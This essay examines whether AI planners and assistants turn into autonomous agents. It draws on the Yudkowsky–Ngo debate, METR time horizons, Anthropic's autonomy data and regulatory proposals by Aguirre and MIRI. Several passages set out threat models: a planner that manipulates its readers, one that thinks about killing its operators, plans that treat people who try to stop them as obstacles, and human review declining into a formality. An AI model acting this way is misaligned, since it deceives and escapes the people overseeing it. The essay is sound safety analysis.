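Programmers tried the loop on a real model in 2023. AutoGPT, a free program released within weeks of OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted the model for an action, carried it out and fed the result back. It often repeated itself or strayed from the task. The program supplied the loop, but most of what makes an agent useful was still missing. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for a planner that can already keep a long plan on course, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

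### A bad plan and a planner that acts

A planner could do harm in two ways. People might carry out a harmful plan because it looks good. Or the planner might act before anyone has approved anything, for example by wording an answer to make its reader do something, or by misusing a tool it was given for research.

A system can write a harmful plan without having any motive. If V scores plans by doses of vaccine and ignores side effects, the highest-scoring plan may skip safety tests. A person who reads the plan can catch this if the plan is simple enough to understand.

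Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the dialogues with Yudkowsky, thought that leaving execution to people was valuable protection. He argued that a written plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it was leading. AI would therefore have to be more intelligent to be dangerous, and could perhaps do a great deal of good before reaching that level. Yudkowsky thought the improvement was insignificant for plans powerful enough to save the world. A design for molecular machines might contain megabytes of instructions for placing atoms, and no one could check what all of them were for. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a system that sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose user retypes them into an email.

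Both could be right, since they had different plans in mind. A person can judge a proposal to test three existing drugs much better than they can judge a DNA sequence that does something no known organism does.

The formula scores a plan by what would happen if people followed it. A system that acts while it plans, by manipulating its readers, has to choose its words for the effects of writing them, which the formula leaves out. Training can encourage this by accident, because people may reward persuasive wording as much as a sound design. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would raise this problem. Yudkowsky agreed that it was a problem, but said that a planner would still be choosing paths to outcomes even if its trainers solved it.

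Describing the real world to a hypothetical planner therefore immediately creates the risk of a harmful plan. But it doesn't by itself create a system that acts while it plans, because the planner still stops when it finishes writing the plan.

Ngo hoped that training could keep manipulation small even in systems that made plans no person could produce. He asked whether developers could get a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He didn't think problem-solving and manipulation were fundamental categories for an AI, and compared them to moving around and thinking, which are largely separate in humans because of how humans evolved. He also suggested training systems that could output only a short outline of a plan, which would leave less room for manipulation.

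Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators. To be safe, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never completed the thought. A percentage is a poor measure here, because hard problems take so much thinking that a small share can still be a lot. If a design takes the equivalent of 100,000 hours of human work, 1 per cent is 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. He also said that the danger of a short outline comes from how hard the system has to work to find the plan. A program that prints "go save the world" is short and perfectly safe, but coming up with that output doesn't require an AI.

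This reply is convincing when applied to a system that really is looking for ways to kill people. It is less convincing when applied to all the thinking a planner does about its readers, because a good planner also has to work out which instructions they can follow. The two men then disagree about whether training can produce a system that thinks about what its readers can follow but hardly ever about how to kill people, and neither had evidence about that.

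Soares gave a reason to worry about the plan itself. A plan that reliably makes someone rich has to work despite competitors, accidents and bad luck, so it must include ways of getting back on course. He compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and mirrors. People who try to stop the plan or change its aim are one more obstacle of the same kind, unless something makes them an exception. People carrying out the plan can abandon it, but only if they realise in time that they should.

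### From chess to the galaxy

These arguments are about very ambitious plans, and it isn't clear how ambitious a plan has to be before they apply. A fictionalised conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth made the case using the example of an Oracle asked for a cure for cancer. Most of the plans that would work would involve gathering resources and power, which help with almost any goal, and most ways of gathering power are bad for other people. The danger therefore comes from the plans themselves, even if no agent has chosen among them.

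Ngo tested this argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in every version, but it clearly fails for chess. Chess programs search for winning moves as hard as they can and have never tried to gain power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy. He then asked what about curing cancer would lead developers to a dangerous agent when chess hadn't.

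One answer was that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Chess is both. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a large company is hard and involves the real world at every step. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the line between safe and unsafe tasks should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard.

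Another answer was that the designers of a chess program can describe everything it can consider, so its list of plans contains only chess moves. A general AI given the same task might buy a stronger chess program or take over more computers. Ngo replied that a highly agentic AI would probably do undesirable things with almost any task. That is very little evidence about how agentic the *first* AI that can do a particular task will be, which was his question.

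The argument also relies on safe plans being rare, and readers disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that picking the best plan out of 100 takes about 7 bits of selection, and picking the best out of 10 billion takes only about 33. But a person who spent 10 hours judging each plan would need more than 11 million years to get through 10 billion. Training doesn't require a perfect plan, though, because people can compare two imperfect attempts and reward the better one, which is how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. This works for plans only if people can tell which of two plans is better, so it fails in the same cases as human checking.

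Ngo's substitutions show that the argument doesn't hold for planning in general. It could still hold for tasks that require the system to search through real-world actions that nobody can list in advance or check afterwards. Curing cancer is partly such a task. Organising trials with thousands of patients is closer to founding a company, but finding patterns in existing tumour data is closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

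### What an agent must know about its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one link between planning and acting. Any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict what its actions will do.

"World model" is a slippery term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for learned simulators, for models that generate video, and for models that predict observations and actions together, among other things. Richens and colleagues mean something specific, which is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their proof makes these assumptions:

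- The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the whole current state, and it always acts the same way in the same circumstances.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences.
- For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

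They don't assume anything about how the agent works or how developers trained it. If p is a true probability and p̂ is the estimate that someone can recover from the agent's choices, then:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from offering the agent pairs of options. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sticks, and you want to know how often the door opens. You ask the robot to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance. You repeat the question with larger and larger values of k. If the robot switches from blue to red when k is about 70, you can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, without looking inside the robot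 or touching the door.

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula limits the error to 0.075 when the goals have up to 101 subgoals, and to 0.0075 when they have up to 10,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the model with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks one of the assumptions.

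An agent that cares only about the next step, however, doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly even if its choices reveal nothing about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes choose at random. The random agents need a failure rate below one half. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two buttons and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that the result holds for slightly less general agents.

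A plan generator counts as an agent in this theorem. The proof is about which action follows from a situation and a goal, regardless of whether a machine or a person performs it. If a planner's plans succeed at many long goals that depend on how people behave, the planner must contain a model of that behavior. This supports Yudkowsky's view that writing plans and carrying them out require much of the same knowledge.

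The support is limited because nobody can list or observe all the states of the real world, and because the planner's model can be inaccurate about rare events. With 101 subgoals and a 10 per cent failure rate, the guarantee for an event with probability 0.001 allows an error of about 0.005, five times the probability itself. A very successful planner could therefore lack an accurate estimate of how often a careful reader misses a trap. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have shown only that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

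The converse doesn't follow. A perfect simulator of the sticky door contains the right probability but doesn't act. Turning a world model into an agent requires adding a goal and a way to search for actions that achieve it. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model could in principle supply good actions for *any* well-defined goal without further experience. In a world with 20 states, a textbook algorithm can find those actions almost instantly. In a world too large for such shortcuts, 50 steps with 5 options each give about 10^35 possible sequences, and finding a good one may be most of the skill. The theorem therefore allows for a system that understands the world but doesn't act in it, and it doesn't estimate how much more training that system would need to act.

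### What it costs to train an agent

Language models provide some evidence about how much extra training a system needs before it can act, because developers train them first to predict text and then to act. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 examples for the second stage. Each example is a record of an entire job, including the model's reasoning, the tools it used, the results and the feedback from people. Professional developers and researchers had encountered 60 of the jobs in their own work, and GPT-5 wrote requests for the other 18 based on changes to public software projects. A typical request is for a board game built in five stages, from drawing the board to programming an opponent that searches several moves ahead.

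The resulting model scored 73.5 per cent on AgencyBench, a test of long software and research jobs. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 45.1 per cent, and three other well-known models scored between 11.9 and 27.5. Xiao and colleagues also report that their model scored 53.7 per cent higher in relative terms than one trained on 10,000 examples, so the other model must have scored about 48 per cent.

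The 78 examples are long, averaging 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. That is still only about three millionths of a trillion tokens, and developers pretrain large language models on many trillions. If these figures measured the whole distance from predicting to acting, that distance would be tiny.

The 78 examples don't show how much training it takes to turn a pure text predictor into an agent, because Xiao and colleagues started from GLM-4.5, which Z.ai had already trained to use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. The examples made a fair agent better, which shows that a system that is already something of an agent needs very little further training to become a good one. A system that has only ever predicted text could need much more.

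A model trained only to predict text learns from many examples of people making plans, using tools and correcting their mistakes, so a few demonstrations may be enough to bring out behaviour it could already imitate. An AI scientist trained on data more like collider results, as Ngo suggested, would probably have much less of this behaviour to bring out.

The comparison with 10,000 examples shows that well-chosen examples can be more useful than a large number of ordinary ones. But all 78 jobs involved software or research, so it doesn't show that agency in general takes little training. Running a shop for a year would test much more of what Ngo meant by agency.

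### How long a task a model can finish

The trait that Ngo most expected language models to lack was coherence over long periods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of it. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

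P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed at 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model is reliable on tasks of that length. It also doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

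| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. It also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, because its current tasks can't measure horizons that long. In the January results, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

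Ngo's expectations fit the start of the table well. GPT-4 could answer questions on more subjects than any one person, but it failed half the time at tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. A system could evidently understand a great deal and still be a very poor agent. The models of early 2026 roughly matched the AI scientist he had imagined, which could work for hours or days but not for a month.

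The stage may not last long. The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. At four months per doubling, models would reach it in a little over a year, although this extrapolates well past the point where METR trusts its measurements. Fairly steady doubling also fits Ngo's guess that each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the last.

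It is harder to tell whether the improvement came from training on long tasks or from models becoming more capable. Ngo theorized that coherence is a separate skill that a system acquires only if training rewards it. The timing is consistent with this, since time horizons grew faster from 2024 onwards, as developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to make models reason at length and use tools. Training on Xiao and colleagues' examples of complete jobs also improved a model that already had plenty of general knowledge.

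Greater general ability could by itself let a model complete longer tasks. Suppose one uncorrected mistake ruins a task. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If it gets 99.9 per cent right, it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. Making a tenth as many mistakes lets it finish tasks about ten times as long, even without training on long tasks. Models can also correct some of their mistakes, and a more knowledgeable model will recognise more of them.

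METR compares finished models, which differ in both respects, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Yudkowsky thought agents might be able to complete tasks much longer than those they trained on. To test this, researchers would also need to know how long the training tasks were, which developers rarely publish.

In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that the first general AI would look just like GPT-3, partly because nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply by giving it more computing power. This was possible with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and he expected it to be possible with the dangerous systems too. Language models gained a similar ability when developers trained them to reason before answering, since a model can now use more computing power to work on a problem for longer. He was right that this ability would matter, but developers added it to the kind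 of model he had thought less likely to become the first general AI.

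## Will people keep assistants as assistants?

An AI that already has some practice at using tools may need only a short program or a little more training to work on its own, but someone has to decide to provide it. The claim that AI built to assist people won't quickly become autonomous can therefore mean either that the change is difficult or that people won't want to make it. If the change is difficult, research can remove the difficulty for everyone at once. Whether people want to make it depends on costs, competitors and the law, and one company's refusal can't stop another from going ahead.

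*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a much fuller case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

### Why agents might win

In response to proposals like Karnofsky's, in which an AI only gives advice, Gwern argues that agents will beat such tools for two reasons. The economic reason is that an agent doesn't have to wait for a person. The technical reason is that a system becomes more intelligent when it can choose its own data, computations and experiments.

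The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that a person spends on approval, and s is how many times faster the AI makes everything else. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of approval. If an AI does the work 60 times faster, the job takes 69 minutes instead of 600, or about 8.7 times faster. No AI could make it more than 10 times faster while the approval still takes an hour. Dropping the approval would have saved a tenth of the time before the AI arrived, but now it would cut the job from 69 minutes to 9. The faster the AI gets, the larger the share of the job's time a company can save by removing the person, even if that person reviews as well as ever.

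The person may also become a worse reviewer. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. He also says the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that the pressure was making their approval a formality.

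Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly in the technical argument. A network acts when it chooses which part of an image to examine, how long to think about a question, which examples to train on, or how to design another network, as well as when it experiments in the outside world.

A system that can choose its own examples may need far less data. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system needs to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 tests. If the system chooses each test, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, which takes 10 tests because 2^10 is 1,024. For some tasks, random data may contain almost nothing worth learning. Gwern points out that a robot arm moving at random will hardly ever grip an object, so a system that only studies recordings of such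 movements has almost no successes to learn from.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which one developers will build first or which is safer.

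Most of the actions on Gwern's list are harmless in themselves. Self-play let AlphaGo explore positions that no human game had reached, but all its actions were moves in a simulated game. A network can also pick its own training examples without having access to money. The technical argument therefore gives good reason to expect strong tools to make many decisions internally, but much less reason to expect them to need freedom to act in the world.

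People can carry out real-world experiments for the AI, as Bengio proposes for Scientist AI. This is more practical when the AI needs 10 well-chosen tests instead of 1,000. But the AI has to see each result before it can choose the next test, so it learns only as fast as the person works, and the technical argument for letting it act on its own becomes the economic one again.

Language models also pose a problem for the technical argument, because they gained most of their general knowledge by predicting text that they did not choose. But GPT-3 could imitate agents well after learning only to predict text, which made Gwern take more seriously the idea that a tool might contain planners of its own. If so, a system may not need to be an agent to become intelligent, but it may become something close to one anyway.

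*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, gives another reason why a tool's owner might let it act as an agent. The owner asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it do the job. This step is easier to notice than a trap hidden in a DNA sequence, and the owner can refuse it, but they may simply agree because they asked for the best plan.

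### When it pays to keep a person

Whether a company keeps a reviewer depends on more than speed. Ignoring everything except money, it gains by removing the reviewer when:

c > (q₁ − q₀) · L

Here c is the cost of reviewing one job, including the delay, q₁ is the chance of a serious mistake without review, q₀ is the chance with review, and L is what a mistake costs the company. Suppose review costs £20 per job and prevents one serious mistake per 1,000 jobs. If a mistake costs the company £5,000, review saves an average of £5 per job, so the company will drop it. If a mistake costs £100,000, review saves an average of £100 per job, so the company will keep it.

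The strongest objection to Gwern's argument is that courts can make L very large by holding companies liable. But liability only works if the victims can find out who harmed them and the company can pay. Even a costly accident doesn't always lead firms to restore human review. In 2012, faulty trading software lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Trading firms did not go back to having people approve every order, because that would have made them too slow to compete. They rely on automatic limits that block orders above a certain size. Such limits are a real alternative to human approval, but they only stop the kinds of harm that someone anticipated.

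People also have a good reason to keep a reviewer while AI is unreliable. As the AI improves, q₁ gets closer to q₀. In advanced chess, q₁ eventually fell below q₀ because the human added more mistakes than they removed.

Some work is so quick to review that keeping a person involved barely slows it down. A writer can accept or reject a program's suggested title for a report in a second, so there is little to gain by taking the writer out. But quick review can also encourage delegation. People have less reason to approve each step if they can easily check the finished work, and they may not need to look at all if a machine can check it.

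Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there". Software is an example of a field where the pressure to adopt them is strong and the law does little to counter it.

### Coding assistants become agents

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, suggested the next few lines of code while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a whole function on request, but the programmer still had to copy the code, run it and report any errors. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on the programmer's own computer. That May, OpenAI and GitHub both introduced agents that work on a job in the background and then propose a set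 of changes. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing systems of several agents that work by themselves for hours.

Assistants took nearly four years to go from suggesting lines of code to completing jobs, so they did not "at once" yield an autonomous system. But there is little sign that reluctance caused the delay. AutoGPT's creator was willing to build an autonomous agent in 2023, but GPT-4 wasn't good enough. When models improved, the companies that sold assistants started selling agents too.

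It is harder to find out how much work people actually delegate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code and on other companies' products that use Anthropic's models. All of the figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used Claude for much of the classifying because privacy rules kept its staff from reading the conversations.

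In Claude Code, a "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Most use is therefore still a quick exchange between a person and an assistant, but a small and growing amount is much longer independent work.

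| What Anthropic measured | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

The first two rows compare new and experienced users of Claude Code, and the third compares simple and complex tasks across other products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how people supervise, with new users approving each action before it happens and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

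Some of the difference may come from which users stay. The users in the first row all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Users that keen may have been willing to delegate from the start.

People still review assistants' work. Even very experienced users keep some manual approval in more than half of their sessions, and a person appears to be involved in 73 per cent of tool calls across other products. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It also includes calls where a person seemed to be involved but may not have approved the action.

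The third row suggests that approval becomes a bottleneck on long jobs. If an agent takes 600 actions in 45 minutes and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one, approval takes 100 minutes, more than twice as long as the work. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It advises governments not to require such approval, saying the requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, but the calculation above doesn't depend on that interest.

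Supervising an assistant by interrupting it is weaker protection than approving its actions, because the person has to notice a problem in time to stop it. That is usually possible in software, where people can test and undo changes. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of tool calls as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

The data also suggest that people's willingness to give models autonomy now lags behind the models' ability. The longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each new model release if ability were the main limit. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Within the company, people intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

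Software may be a poor guide to other work. It accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field makes up more than a few per cent. In law or medicine, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, so trust may grow more slowly. But companies also have a stronger incentive to do without reviewers who are expensive.

### Making autonomy expensive

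Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to change these incentives. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants society to build "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of the three or is guaranteed to stay under human control.

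His definitions are roughly these:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily make it do so.
- It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks that its developers didn't deliberately train it for, and can learn new ones.
- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

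Self-driving cars are autonomous but not general. AlphaFold is intelligent, but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre classed GPT-4 as general but not strongly autonomous or intelligent.

The more of these properties a system has, the more its developer would have to do. If a system has one, the developer might need official approval before release, depending on the risk. If it has two, the developer would have to register the system before training it and pass independent audits before releasing it. If it has all three, the developer would need permission to begin training, and would then have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. Nobody could train any system with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, which is more than had been used to train any model at the time.

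Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would begin with liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer was not at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. This makes L much larger in the formula above. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable.

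This gives companies a reason to keep a person in the loop, but only if the law can recognise a system that really is passive. Aguirre's strict test requires a passive system to have very little ability to take actions or perform complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". A system sold as a chatbot doesn't qualify if a customer could turn it into an agent with a few lines of code. Aguirre admits it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting its ability to plan, or designing it to avoid questions about what to do.

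One of his own examples of Tool AI, advanced coding assistants, shows how hard it is to keep systems within that safer category. His essay is dated less than two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Code. The leading coding agents run on general language models, do expert-level work on many subjects and complete long tasks with little oversight, so by his definitions they probably have all three properties.

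Aguirre thinks an AI with expert knowledge of viruses should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, so he doesn't treat narrowness as proof of safety either.

### How a treaty would exempt narrow systems

Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted a more restrictive plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to make superintelligence safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement. The drafters say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

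The agreement would let anyone carry out a training run of up to 10^22 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would ban anything larger. The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would permit. People could keep using models that already exist.

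Many narrow systems would need no exemption because they use little computation. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. That puts AlphaFold at about 2 × 10^20 operations, one-fiftieth of the level at which monitoring would begin.

The size of a training run is only a stand-in for the model's generality, and it becomes a less reliable one as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25, which is more than GPT-4 took. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on more capable general models. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, such as those on a fixed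 list.

These limits on research come with an explicit exemption for narrow AI. It covers safe, "application-specific" activities, with self-driving cars as the main example. "Application-specific" describes what a system is for, while Aguirre's definition of narrow also depends on how the system was made. He defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks that its developers specifically designed and trained it to do.

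The two tests can give different results for a general model that a company restricts to one use. Suppose a company takes a model as large as GPT-4, trains it a little more on tax law, and blocks questions about anything else. Its application is specific, but the model keeps its other abilities, and the block is like the camera check in the blue-car example. Aguirre's test would correctly classify the system as not narrow.

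Regulators could also miss the general model if they counted only the computation used for the extra training. If the extra training on tax law took 10^21 operations, that run alone would fall well below MIRI's monitoring threshold. Aguirre closes this gap by adding the original model's training to the total. When a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, he also adds the larger model's training.

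Limits on how people use a model are much harder to enforce than limits on training it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Once the model exists, someone has to keep checking that every copy does only what its owner promised. Scher and colleagues say that controlling the use of dangerous models would take more invasive measures than their agreement contains, so they want to stop development before anyone trains such a model. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

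Aguirre's phrase "modest modification" comes closer to the right test, because it depends on how near a system is to acting by itself rather than on what its owner uses it for. A court would need a number to apply it. A regulator could, for example, give a team of engineers a month and a fixed budget to turn the system into an agent, or to get it working on subjects outside its permitted use. If they failed, the system would qualify.

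Even then, the result would hold only for the methods the engineers knew. Given how AutoGPT fared, GPT-4 might well have passed in 2023. Someone could later find a better way to turn the same model into an agent, and a developer that had already published the model's parameters could not take them back.

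## Do today's systems solve different tasks with shared abilities?

Engineers can more easily adapt an AI tax adviser to chemistry if the model already uses the same abilities for both subjects. Researchers have looked for shared abilities by comparing models' scores on many tests, by training a model in one subject and testing it in others, and by examining which parts of a network each task uses. Psychologists used the first method on people long before AI models existed.

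### A general factor in school marks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, even in subjects as different as French and music. He measured this with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means one set of marks predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other. The correlation between marks in French and English was 0.67.

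With a correlation of 0.67, English marks account for about 45 per cent of the variation in French marks. That share is the square of the correlation (0.67² ≈ 0.45), though people sometimes take it to be 67 per cent.

Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, a single number for each pupil that affects their marks in every subject. Each subject has its own correlation with this factor, which statisticians call its loading. If two subjects have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data the loadings are about 0.88 for French and 0.80 for English, which gives:

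0.88 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70

That is close to the actual 0.67, so one number per pupil explains most of what the two subjects have in common.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can appear without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities, and each school subject draws on a random 670 of them. Any two subjects then share about 449 abilities, and the correlation between them is about 449/670, or 0.67. Differences in many small abilities would therefore look like differences in one general ability.

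Either explanation would make French and English close. If Thomson was right, a pupil who improves the small abilities needed for French also improves most of those needed for English.

### Models that do well on one test do well on others

Language models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on more than a dozen tests. The median correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. For pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs in the same category.

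*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed AI models' test scores as one might analyse pupils' marks across school subjects. A single factor explained 90 per cent of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent across 156 models and ten tests. In people, according to Krakauer, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

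These percentages depend mainly on the average correlation. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, then:

share explained by the first factor = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the formula gives 80 per cent. Krakauer found the same figure on four of the tests for models from mid-2024. A large general factor therefore describes how scores rise together but doesn't explain why.

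### Why scores might rise together

Among phones sold between 2005 and 2025, those with better cameras tend to have more storage. Cameras and memory chips work differently, but manufacturers improved both because customers wanted both.

Krakauer gives similar reasons to be careful with language models. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies train them with well-known tests in mind. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

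A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common, and a model's score on each is the developer's overall investment plus an independent amount of luck. If V is the variance of investment and U is the variance of luck, then:

correlation = V / (V + U)

If investment has four times the variance of luck, the correlation is 0.8. That is higher than the correlation between French and English in Spearman's data, even though the model's two abilities share nothing.

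Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Yudkowsky's argument about shared subproblems suggests something like the deep world, while Hanson's argument about thousands of small insights suggests something like the contingent one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the general factor is poor evidence for either view.

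The variation left after removing the general factor is more informative. In Epoch AI's data, the first factor captured about half the variance, and the second was only borderline significant. The second factor separated models good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It is also slight evidence for Ngo's view that skill at mathematics and skill at acting can develop separately.

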